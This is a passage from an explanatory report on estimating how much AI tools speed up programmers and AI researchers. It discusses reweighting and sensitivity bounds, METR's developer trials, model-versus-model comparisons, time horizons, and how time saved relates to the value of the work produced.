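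They matched closely for third-grade maths, third-grade reading and suspensions, but not for fifth-grade test scores. Stuart and colleagues suspect that some principals volunteered because their schools had discipline problems, which tend to appear in the later grades and which the statewide data did not fully capture. This check can reveal some missing variables but can miss others, because it compares outcomes without the treatment, and a variable could change the treatment's effect without affecting those outcomes.

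Small strata give imprecise estimates even when the trial includes every type of work and records every modifier. If METR's 246 tasks had been 80% small fixes and 20% new code, only about 49 would have involved new code. With the same noise as in METR's trial, a time ratio of 0.70 for those tasks would have a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.99. New code also has twice the weight in the target as in the trial, which magnifies the error. Allowing for sampling error in both measured strata widens the target's range from 0.81–1.02 to roughly 0.69–1.13. Dividing the tasks by four yes-or-no features would leave about 15 in each of 16 strata, and each stratum's ratio would be uncertain by a factor of almost 1.9 in either direction.

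The correction also fails when several mechanisms change together. For example, one trial on old code with strict reviewers might find a time ratio of 1.2, while another on new code with lenient reviewers finds 0.6. The target has new code and strict reviewers. If the age of the code explains the whole difference between the trials, the target's ratio is 0.6, but if the reviewers explain it, the ratio is 1.2. Adding thousands of tasks to either trial would not help separate these explanations, but a third trial, on old code with lenient reviewers, might. The real trials of programmers have the same problem because they differ from one another in several ways.

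Mechanisms can also change together in the target. When code becomes quicker to write, a laboratory's staff may run more experiments, which changes the shares in the formula. The extra experiments then have to share limited computing capacity, which changes the time ratios. Updating the shares but keeping the old ratios would correct for only part of the change.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

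When the data cannot determine the target effect, a researcher can calculate the range of effects compatible with the data and some stated assumptions. The range of 0.81 to 1.02 in the worked example is a simple case. Its width, 0.21, is the share of work missing from the trial (0.30) multiplied by the width of the range assumed for that work (0.7), so a forecaster can see how much of the uncertainty comes from long experiments.

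Sensitivity analysis applies the same idea to the ratios that the trial did measure. Dahabreh and colleagues recommend it because the trial's data cannot confirm that the strata capture every relevant difference. Their companion paper, *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019), describes a version that does not require detailed knowledge of the missing variables. In the worked example, if the true ratios for small fixes and new code in the target could differ from the trial's by a factor of up to 1.2 in either direction, the target's range becomes 0.70 to 1.15. A forecaster could also calculate how large the error would have to be to change the conclusion. If long experiments have a ratio of 0.85, the two measured ratios would have to be about 14% higher in the target than in the trial to cancel out AI's benefit.

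Bounds depend heavily on their assumptions. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, studied the case where settings differ in more ways than there are trials. They used the seven microcredit trials that Meager had compared, leaving out one country at a time and predicting microcredit's effect on household revenue there from the other six trials. Six trials allow only five independent comparisons, but they described the differences in lending conditions with nine terms, so many combinations of values for those terms fitted the data equally well.

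They then added assumptions one at a time. For Bosnia, the first two limited the size of each term's effect and ruled out higher interest rates making loans more beneficial. These left a range about 4,390 revenue units wide that included both gains and losses. A third assumption, that no interaction between lending conditions matters more than any single condition, narrowed the range to between 37 and 127. The Bosnian trial's actual estimate was 80.

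Boyarsky and colleagues show that this apparent success is fragile. After they allowed for sampling error, the range ran from about −1,070 to 1,407. In four of the seven ways they split the data for estimation, no set of values satisfied all the assumptions. They could not tell whether the effect was positive when they used a milder version of the third assumption, which compared each interaction only with the two conditions involved in it. For Morocco, whose lending conditions were less like those in the other trials, all three assumptions together still left a range of −1,653 to 4,763. The narrow range for Bosnia therefore came mostly from one strong assumption, though the method makes that assumption explicit. A forecaster using AI trials would have fewer comparable experiments than this and probably more differences to explain.

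### What an AI trial would have to record

Researchers should choose the target before the trial, because it determines what to record. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends defining the people, tasks and organisational setting to which the results are meant to apply, and treating a single study as evidence about one configuration only. Medicine already has a reporting standard, CONSORT-AI, for trials of AI systems. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), it covers the system's version, how it fits into clinical work, how people interact with it and what errors it makes.

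A trial of AI coding tools would need to record similar details, plus every plausible effect modifier for every task. METR's early-2025 trial recorded more of this information than most trials, but it was not designed to be reweighted to match a laboratory.

| What the method needs | METR's early-2025 trial |
|---|---|
| Expected time without AI for each task | Recorded before random assignment |
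| Familiarity with the type of task | Recorded for about half of the tasks |
| Projects of different ages and sizes | No small, new projects |
| Different standards for accepting code | High standards throughout |
| Practice with the tools | Self-reported, with at least one large error |

The forecaster also needs the same variables from the target, with the same definitions. A company may not want to share records of individual tasks, but summaries could be enough for some purposes. For example, *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model* (Andridge, Song and West, 2025) presents a sensitivity analysis that requires only summary data on the target population's characteristics. The shares of AI-free working time are harder to obtain, because a laboratory's staff now rarely work without AI. Staff could estimate how long a sample of their tasks would take without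 it. Such forecasts were informative in METR's trial, so this might give usable shares even if many individual estimates were wrong.

METR's published data could therefore support an estimate for other experienced developers on mature projects with a different mix of tasks. An estimate for a frontier laboratory would also need assumptions about new projects, lower standards and long experiments, and those assumptions would largely determine the answer.

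A better trial would deliberately include the types of work that matter in the target, even if they are rare among the people who are easiest to recruit. The gain in precision would be modest, however. If a trial the size of METR's devoted a fifth of its tasks to long experiments, and those tasks were no noisier than METR's, it would measure the time ratio for long experiments to within a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. The top of that interval would be about twice the bottom, whereas the top of the range guessed in the worked example, 0.5 to 1.2, is 2.4 times the bottom.

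## Newer tools, selective participants and the loss of the AI-free comparison

Reweighting can adjust a trial's result to a different mix of people and tasks, but only for the tools the trial tested. Nobody in a trial from early 2025 could have used the tools of late 2026, so the trial has no data to reweight for a forecast about those tools.

Repeating a trial with current tools works less well for AI than repeating a trial does for most medical treatments. AI tools can change while a trial is running, and the people who value them most increasingly refuse to work without them. A drug is still the same a year later, and enough patients will accept a chance of getting the placebo.

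Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run experiments on how AI affects human performance. One had noticed that a publicly available model was refusing far more requests than when the team began designing its study. If such a change reaches everyone in a trial at once, the comparison between the groups stays fair, but the result averages over several versions of the tool. If it reaches only some participants, the comparison may be biased.

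### METR's second trial

METR started a second trial of open-source programmers in August 2025. Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and METR recruited 47 new ones. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and supplied data on more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. Some of the new developers' projects were smaller, newer and less mature than those in the first trial. METR kept the same design but paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

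| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speed ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Neither group's result rules out zero effect, but the change since the first trial is clearer. The returning developers' speed ratio was 1.22, compared with 0.84 in the first trial, which suggests that newer tools and more practice with them raised the ratio by a factor of about 1.45. If the errors in the two trials are independent, the interval for that factor is roughly 1.05 to 2.0. However, the 0.84 describes all 16 original developers, and the ten who returned may have differed from the six who did not.

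The new developers' result is a little surprising. If AI helps more with new code, as Michels and colleagues conjecture, this group should have gained more than the returning developers. But the gap between the two groups is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2026) call these data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect. Based on conversations with participants, they think it likely that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they consider the trial very weak evidence of how much more.

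### Why the estimate is probably too low

A growing share of developers told METR that they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks they had chosen themselves. The later trial therefore lacked the developers with the highest expectations of AI. Those developers may not have gained the most, because participants in the first trial badly misjudged AI's effect on them. Lower pay than in the first trial probably also put people off, so the refusals alone don't show that the tools had improved.

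Among developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has eleven tasks. Ten of them take two hours each by hand, and AI cuts that time by 10%. The other takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI.

| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time ratio | Speed ratio |
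|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten short tasks | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| One long task | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 10 |
| All the work | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

If the developer submits only the short tasks, the trial will find a speed ratio of 1.11, although AI has doubled the developer's speed overall. Submitting the long task as well would only partly fix this, because a regression like the one in METR's first trial gives every task equal weight and would produce a time ratio of 0.74 instead of 0.50.

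As in the reweighting example, the time ratio for all the work is an average weighted by hours without AI, which limits how large a speedup could be hidden in METR's data. At least half of the developers surveyed did not report withholding any tasks. If they had about as much work as the others, the withheld share could not be much more than half. With half the work withheld, even if AI did all of it instantly, the returning developers' time ratio would fall only from 0.82 to 0.41, a speedup of 2.4 times. So withheld tasks alone probably don't hide an average speedup of four times or more among the people who took part. This calculation is rough and excludes the developers who refused to take part.

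Unfinished tasks are more damaging to a trial in principle, because they undermine the random assignment. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. Suppose AI halves the time every task takes, but developers without AI give up on the hard ones. The completed tasks then include easy ones that took one hour and hard ones that took ten with AI, but only easy ones that took two hours without it, so AI seems to slow people down. Adjusting for developers' advance forecasts, as METR did in its first trial, would remove the part of this bias that comes from tasks they knew would be hard.

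Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble recording their time. A developer might leave one agent fixing a bug, work on a new feature with another, and finish both within an hour. If each job would have taken an hour by hand and the developer logs an hour for each, the time ratio is 1.0 even though AI has doubled the output. Developers could also overstate the time AI saves by logging only the minutes they spend writing prompts and forgetting the time spent checking the results.

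Some developers said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote. Writing extra tests with AI would make it look slower than it is, and writing careless code with it would make it look faster. Others had begun choosing different kinds of tasks, which changes the value of their output as well as their speed.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound, which seems right for the developers and tasks that selection removed. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found that AI saved more time than average on tasks where developers had predicted large savings, which are the tasks they had most reason to hold back from the trial. But METR's conclusion is a judgement about which biases are largest, and the trial provides no way to measure them.

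### Comparing one model with another

If people won't work without AI, researchers can give everyone AI and vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot of this design. All participants tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and allowed eight hours of active human work. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

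This design removes the worst problems of the second trial. METR chooses the task, so participants cannot hold it back, and they do not have to give up AI. The task is also AI research, which is much closer to a laboratory's work than maintaining an open-source library is.

It also covered only one task, which a computer can score by timing the script. AI companies can train models directly on problems that a computer can score, so the gain may be smaller on research where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. Counting only active human time leaves out any hours the model worked alone, which matter to a company waiting for the result.

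The figure of 1.8 also depends on the performance level METR chose as the endpoint. Early improvements to a slow script are usually much easier than later ones, so the newer model's advantage could be quite different at the level that Opus 4.6 users reached after two hours. Because METR assigned each person, rather than each task, to a model, one unusually good programmer could also affect the result a great deal. METR had earlier warned that assigning by developer makes effects harder to detect.

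Even if 1.8 is exactly right, it is the gain from replacing one model with another. The gain over no AI at all would be

T_none / T_new = (T_none / T_old) × (T_old / T_new)

where each T is the time the work takes with no AI, the older model or the newer model. The pilot estimates the last factor. Multiplying is valid if both factors come from the same kind of people doing the same work to the same standard, because T_old then cancels. The missing factor requires a trial of Opus 4.6 against no AI, which is the kind of trial that developers no longer want to join.

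A forecaster could instead multiply an older result, the returning developers' 1.22, by 1.8 to get 2.2, but T_old would mean different things in the two factors. The 1.22 comes from software maintenance, mostly with models older than Opus 4.6, so the product also leaves out any improvement between those models and Opus 4.6.

Multiplying speedups also goes wrong if AI speeds up only part of the job. If an eight-hour day is half coding and half other work, a model that doubles coding speed shortens the day to six hours, a speed ratio of 1.33. A second model makes coding another 1.8 times faster, so the same work takes 5.1 hours and the ratio for the whole day is 1.57. Multiplying 1.33 by 1.8 gives 2.4, which is impossible here because the four hours of other work limit the ratio to 2.

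The US government accidentally created another comparison between models in June 2026, when an export-control directive cut off all customers' access to Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses this gap as a natural experiment. It measures developers' merge rate, which is the share of their proposed code changes that projects accept, before the model's release, while it was available, during the suspension and afterwards. The estimated effect is

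(change in merge rate among Fable 5 users) − (change among developers who never used it)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a holiday. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The same study also compares developers' work in the week before and the week after each of eight model upgrades between February and September 2026. It concludes, as its title indicates, that better benchmark scores did not lead to more finished work.

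This need not conflict with METR's 1.8, because the two studies measured different things. A developer who makes the same proposals in half the time will have the same merge rate. The upgrade analysis counted merged changes per week, which could detect extra speed, but developers chose when to upgrade and had only a week to adapt. Reviewers may also have been unable to accept changes any faster. The natural experiment is therefore weak evidence about speed, though it suggests that a faster model doesn't automatically produce more accepted work.

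### Predicting the effect from training compute

A forecaster with no trial of the new tools can try to predict their effect from characteristics of the models. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested this with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did short professional tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. The models differed in release date and in the computing power used to train them. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if expert graders rated it highly.

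Merali fitted a trend to the logarithm of task time:

log T = α + β × m

Here m is the number of months from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to the model's release. The yearly change in task time is exp(12β) − 1, which came to −8%. In a separate estimate, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced task time by 6.3%. At those rates, halving task time would take more than eight years of progress, or more than ten tenfold increases in compute.

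METR's pilot found a time saving of 45% between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. Merali's trend would predict about 4%, because Anthropic released the two models less than half a year apart.

Much of that difference probably comes from how people used the models. Merali's participants had a text-only chatbot with limited access to other software, and their tasks took an average of 26 minutes. AI raised their earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks but by only $0.34 on tasks that required several steps with other tools. Coding agents are designed for the second kind of work, so a trend measured with chatbots may be much slower than the trend for agents. Merali cites the limited software access as a reason the results may understate what current models can do.

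The quality of the models' unaided work rose steadily with training compute, but the quality of work by people using those models did not. Merali attributes this to people stopping once the result is good enough. That makes sense when a better report earns nothing extra, but researchers looking for a better algorithm have more reason to continue.

Part of the 8% trend may reflect the difference between having AI and not having it, rather than how quickly new models improve on old ones. Merali assigned people without AI a value of zero for m, so the fitted line would slope downwards even if all 13 models had been equally helpful.

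The rate also depends on the occupation and the measure. In an earlier experiment with translators, reported in a 2024 paper also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, each tenfold increase in compute raised earnings per minute by 16.1%. A forecaster would need the equivalent figure for AI researchers using agents, but neither experiment included such researchers.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a large set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In the original method the curve is equivalent to

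p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

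A model with a 27-hour horizon does not make anyone 27 times faster. Suppose a person spends half an hour instructing the model and checking its work, and does the whole task by hand if the model fails. The expected time with AI is then

0.5 + (1 − p) × t hours

The table applies this to two tasks, with b set to 1. The assumptions are illustrative, and half an hour is optimistic for checking 20 hours' worth of work.

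| Time horizon | Success on a 2-hour task | Speed ratio | Success on a 20-hour task | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33% | 1.1 | 5% | 1.0 |
| 27 hours | 93% | 3.1 | 57% | 2.2 |
| 729 hours | 99.7% | 4.0 | 97% | 19 |

On the two-hour task, the first 27-fold increase in the horizon nearly triples the speed ratio, but the second adds little because most of the remaining time is spent on instructions and checking. On the 20-hour task, the second increase matters far more. The effect of a longer horizon therefore depends on how long the tasks are and how quickly someone can check the results, and the horizon contains no information about either.

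Model performance also depends on the kind of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI capability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing research directions is probably more like these tasks than the coding problems behind the 27-hour figure.

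The horizon of an individual model is also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives the estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the model, and for many of the long ones METR had guessed the human time instead of measuring it. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered this much too low. The November figure of 27 hours was close to the January prediction, although METR had changed the set of tasks in between.

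The growth rate of METR's time horizons is less uncertain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size moves the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months. The growth rate might also be biased if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

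So a forecaster can be fairly confident that the models in a 2025 trial were much less capable than those of late 2026, and can estimate how many doublings separate them. Turning doublings into a speed ratio requires trials at several points along the trend, with similar people and tasks each time. METR's two trials of programmers come closest to this, but they provide only two points, and METR considers the second unreliable.

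### What trial designers recommend

Paskov and colleagues conducted their interviews in July and August 2025, when METR's second trial was just beginning, but the researchers they interviewed had already run into similar problems. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants and many of which concerned biological risks. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the advice comes mostly from outside researchers.

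Several interviewees wanted researchers to define each trial's question more clearly. Readers often treat a study of how well people use AI today as evidence about what will happen after a few years of practice. The two can differ a lot, since a complete beginner may gain nothing from a tool that would be very useful to them six months later. Recommended fixes include measuring participants' AI skills, spreading skilled users evenly between the groups, and training everyone before the trial starts.

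They also wanted trials to specify what the comparison group is allowed to use. "Without AI" is no longer a clear condition, because programmers had automatic code completion before they had language models, and AI has since become part of many everyday tools. If each new trial compares AI with whatever is normal at the time, trials could find small gains each year while the total gain becomes very large. One interviewee compared this to a frog in slowly heated water. Standard comparison conditions would let researchers measure the total gain, provided they kept using the old ones.

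Fixed versions of models would help for the same reason. The interviewees mainly wanted them so that a tool would not change mid-study. But if AI companies kept an old model available for years, researchers could also test each new model against it on the same tasks, producing an unbroken series of comparisons. Shared libraries of tasks would make this easier. They could also store how long people took to do the tasks without AI, measured while researchers could still find volunteers to work that way, although those times become less useful as models master the tasks.

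Where a trial does need an AI-free group, the researchers suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI websites, and offering an amnesty at the end to encourage people who cheated to admit it. These measures suit short studies in controlled conditions. Over weeks of ordinary work, people share tips with colleagues and find ways around the rules, so more realistic trials usually have more AI use in the AI-free group.

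METR's own plans involve similar compromises. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay should persuade more people to work without AI for a while. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would stop them from holding back individual tasks, but would drive away even more of the people who dislike working without it. METR has also examined 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code, to see whether such transcripts could provide an upper limit on the time saved. This method requires no AI-free group, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

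Companies often give a new tool to some staff before others because they can't supply everyone at once. One of Paskov's interviewees pointed to this as an opportunity for a trial, though companies mostly don't use it. If they chose the order at random, they could test the tool without taking away one that staff already rely on. At a frontier laboratory, such a trial would use the right people, tasks and models. However, it would measure only what the newest tool adds to the previous one. Colleagues in the two groups would also still share code, reviewers and computers, so some of the effect would spread to the people who were waiting.

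## From time saved to value produced

Even a trial inside a frontier laboratory, with the right people, tasks and models, would measure only the time saved. If AI let researchers finish the trial's tasks three times as fast, their output might not triple, because they would change what they work on. People with AI spend more of their time on tasks it has made faster, and some of that work is worth far less than the time it would have taken without AI.

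In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) treat this as a choice about how to spend a fixed number of working hours. They give formulas for uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value, and work out when one must be larger than another.

### Three measures of uplift

Let t_j(0) be the time task j takes without AI and t_j(1) the time it takes with AI. Let x_j(0) be how many times a person does the task in a day without AI, and x_j(1) how many times they do it once AI is available. Then

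uplift on old tasks = Σ t_j(0) x_j(0) / Σ t_j(1) x_j(0)

uplift on new tasks = Σ t_j(0) x_j(1) / Σ t_j(1) x_j(1)

uplift in value = u(1) / u(0)

where u(0) and u(1) are the value of a day's work without AI and with it. The two time measures differ only in whether they use the old day's work or the new day's.

Under some assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Economists have known an equivalent result about prices since the 1920s. When the price of something falls, the saving on the amount a household used to buy understates the household's gain, and the saving on the amount it buys now overstates it. AI reduces the hours that tasks take, which is analogous to a fall in price.

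METR illustrates the inequality with an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests. Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but does not help with documents. The engineer keeps the same split, so daily output rises from four documents and four pull requests to four documents and eight pull requests.

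The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 33%. The new day's work would take 12 hours without AI instead of eight, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 50%. The uplift in value depends on how well extra pull requests substitute for documents. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, or 41%.

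These figures are close together because AI's effect is modest. They spread out when AI saves more time. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the engineer's daily output rises from four documents and 0.8 pull requests to four of each. The uplift is then 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. The last row of the table extends the example to a twentyfold speedup.

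| Speedup on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 5 times | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 20 times | 1.90 | 4.47 | 10.5 |

The choice between the two time measures matters more the more AI speeds up the work. A forecaster could use either as a rough estimate of value when the speedup is twofold, but when it is twentyfold, one is less than half the true figure and the other is more than double it.

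### Why value lies between the two time measures

Both bounds follow from what the engineer chose to do and could have done instead, which economists call revealed preference.

The first example shows why the lower bound holds. With AI, the engineer could keep the old mix of work and do 1.33 times as much of everything in eight hours, producing 1.33 times the value. If the engineer picks a different mix, it must be worth at least that much.

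The upper bound comes from the engineer's choice before AI. The new mix would have taken 12 hours by hand, so the engineer could have done two-thirds of it in a day, for two-thirds of its value. The engineer chose the old mix instead, so it must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one. Value therefore can't have risen by more than a factor of 1.5.

This argument assumes that people choose their tasks to produce as much value as possible and know how much AI helps with each. It also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. That may not hold in research, where a team might be able to act on only a few of the extra results. The true gain in value could then be smaller than the uplift on old tasks.

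Cunningham and Whitfill instead measure value in hours, by how many times as long someone without AI would need to produce work of equal value. If value doesn't double when output doubles, this multiple depends on whether the work must match the value of the old day's work or the new day's. The lower bound still holds for the old day's value, and the upper bound for the new day's.

The order can reverse when people choose their tasks for other reasons. METR's note mentions mistaken beliefs about AI, time spent learning to use it and poor incentives to be productive. Suppose the engineer in the first example spends two hours on pull requests and six on documents, hoping to learn how to write documents with AI, although AI doesn't yet save any time on them. The day's output is six documents and four pull requests, which would take ten hours by hand. The uplift is 1.25 on new tasks, below the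 1.33 on old tasks, and the uplift in value is lower still, at 1.22.

There is a serious possibility that people's beliefs are mistaken, because the developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. The inequality is a good guide to which way a time measure is likely to be wrong, but it does not guarantee that the true value lies in between.

### Tasks people do only because AI made them cheap

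METR uses the name "Cadillac task" for work that someone does only because AI has made it cheap. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the uplift on new tasks is

(36 + 120) / 40 = 3.9

If the website would have taken 1,200 hours by hand, the uplift on new tasks would be 30.9, even though the website would be no more useful. This is why Cunningham and Whitfill warn that the new-task measure can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor.

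We can still infer a range for the website's value from the academic's choices. The academic didn't build it when it would have taken 120 hours, but did when AI cut that to four, so it is worth between 4 and 120 hours of their other work. If last year's tools would have cut the job to 20 hours and the academic still didn't build it, the upper limit falls to 20. The uplift in value is then between 1.0 and 1.4.

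Cunningham and Whitfill describe a similar experience that one of them had with personal apps. Earlier tools had already made apps easier to build, but this author started making them only when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which felt like an enormous productivity gain. But the author had built almost no apps before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much.

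Cunningham and Whitfill think such tasks may partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while national productivity grows only modestly. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if those workers overestimated the time they save, or if everyone else was slow to adopt AI.

Work that people do only because AI has made it less laborious can still be important. A laboratory might now run an experiment that previously took too much work, and it might turn out to be the most important one of the year. The time saved could be the same for that experiment as for a decorative chart, so someone has to judge what the work was worth.

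METR (2026) ran into this problem when it studied coding transcripts from seven of its technical staff. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work by hand, then divided this by the time staff had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed a message to the AI. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across staff. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

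METR considers these figures a soft upper limit on uplift. The language model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of people's own, but tended to be too high. For one staff member, 3.5 of the eight pull requests that METR checked would not have existed without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken by hand. If those extra pull requests were worthless, a fourfold time saving on that person's AI-assisted work would amount to a 2.1-fold uplift in value.

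The transcripts also leave out everything staff did without AI. If someone spends four hours coding four times as fast with AI and four hours in meetings, the uplift across that day's tasks is 2.5 times.

### Estimating value from time shares

A common shortcut, Hulten's theorem, requires only the share of working time that each task took before AI, s_j, and the speedup on that task. In proportional form,

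ln(uplift in value) ≈ Σ s_j × ln[t_j(0) / t_j(1)]

The approximation assumes that when a task takes a fifth as long, people do it five times as often, so its share of their time stays the same. In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, is 1. METR's engineer does exactly this, and the formula gives the correct uplifts of 1.41 and 2.24.

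Tamkin and McCrory applied this method to the whole US economy for Anthropic in 2025. They had Claude read 100,000 conversations with users and estimate how long each task would take with and without its help. The average saving was 80%, a fivefold speedup. They then matched the conversations to O*NET, an American database of the tasks in each occupation.

According to METR, people regularly used Claude for about 11% of those tasks, weighted by wages. The formula gives 0.11 × ln(5) = 0.177, which METR reports as a productivity gain of around 17%. Spread over ten years, that is about 1.8% a year.

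The assumption about substitution has a large effect on this estimate. If people can't usefully do more of the tasks that AI speeds up, the gain is just the uplift on old tasks:

1 / (0.89 + 0.11/5) = 1.10

or 10%. If they keep spending 11% of their time on those tasks, the uplift on new tasks is 0.89 + 0.11 × 5 = 1.44, or 44%.

METR mainly objects that the fivefold speedup applies to particular requests, whereas the 11% refers to broad groups of tasks. For example, one O*NET task for translators covers legal documents, scientific works and news reports. Someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French may well save 80% of the time, but that doesn't mean Claude would save 80% on the work translators did before they had it. People bring Claude the requests it handles best, and they may make more of those requests because it handles them well. If the fivefold speedup applied to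 only a tenth of the earlier work in each group, the formula would give a gain of about 1.8% instead of 17%.

Anthropic acknowledges that the estimate may also be too high because the conversations don't show how long people spent checking and correcting the results afterwards. But Tamkin and McCrory assumed no gain on tasks outside their sample and left out any effect of AI on innovation, which could make the estimate too low.

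A forecaster can easily make the same mistake about researchers. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and records of their AI use show a fivefold speedup. Hulten's formula gives an uplift of 2.24. If AI gave that speedup on only a fifth of the old coding work and didn't help with the rest, the correct figure would be 1.17.

### Which measure each kind of study provides

How researchers choose the tasks and the outcome largely determines what a study measures.

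| Design | Example | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Time people on one task set by the researchers | Peng and colleagues' web server | Time saved on that task only |
| Randomise AI use across tasks that participants choose | METR's two trials of developers | Between old and new tasks |
| Estimate from transcripts how long work would have taken by hand | METR's study of its staff | New tasks done with AI |
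| Randomise access for weeks and count output | Pull requests at three companies | Value, if the extra output is as useful as the old |
| Randomise access for months and measure results | Profits of Kenyan entrepreneurs | Value |

METR considers its own trials hard to classify. Developers listed their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, so they had some reason to avoid listing work that was worthwhile only with AI. In the first trial, they did not seem to change their tasks because of AI, so the result is probably close to the uplift on old tasks. By the second trial, some developers had changed what they worked on, but many withheld the tasks they most wanted AI for.

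A research forecast needs the uplift in value. Serial researcher uplift measures the same quantity in hours, as the speedup researchers would need without AI to produce work of equal value. "Value" must mean value to the company's research, which may differ from what an individual researcher enjoys or gets praised for.

Redwood Research distinguishes serial researcher uplift from "current work acceleration", which is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This is the uplift on new tasks, and a company could truthfully report a large number for it even if AI adds much less to its research.

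No trial has measured how much AI increases the value of what AI researchers produce. A trial using the work they did before AI would give a lower bound if the assumptions hold, but the table of speedups shows how far below the true value that bound could be. The Kenyan design is more direct, but a laboratory has no equivalent of monthly profits for each researcher, and the value of a good research idea may take a long time to become clear.

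### Asking people about value

Surveys can ask about value directly. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics, other researchers and managers. One question asked how AI had changed the speed of their work, and three asked about its value:

- how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's
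- how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. This fits the inequality if respondents were thinking about their current tasks when they answered the speed question. METR had expected a larger gap, because tasks like the academic's website can greatly raise the speed figure.

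The questions about months and fractions were supposed to give equivalent answers about value, but the answers differed noticeably. METR also expected higher answers to the question about copies, since several people have to coordinate, but did not clearly find them. Respondents may not have thought hard about what each question meant, and many complained that the survey was too long.

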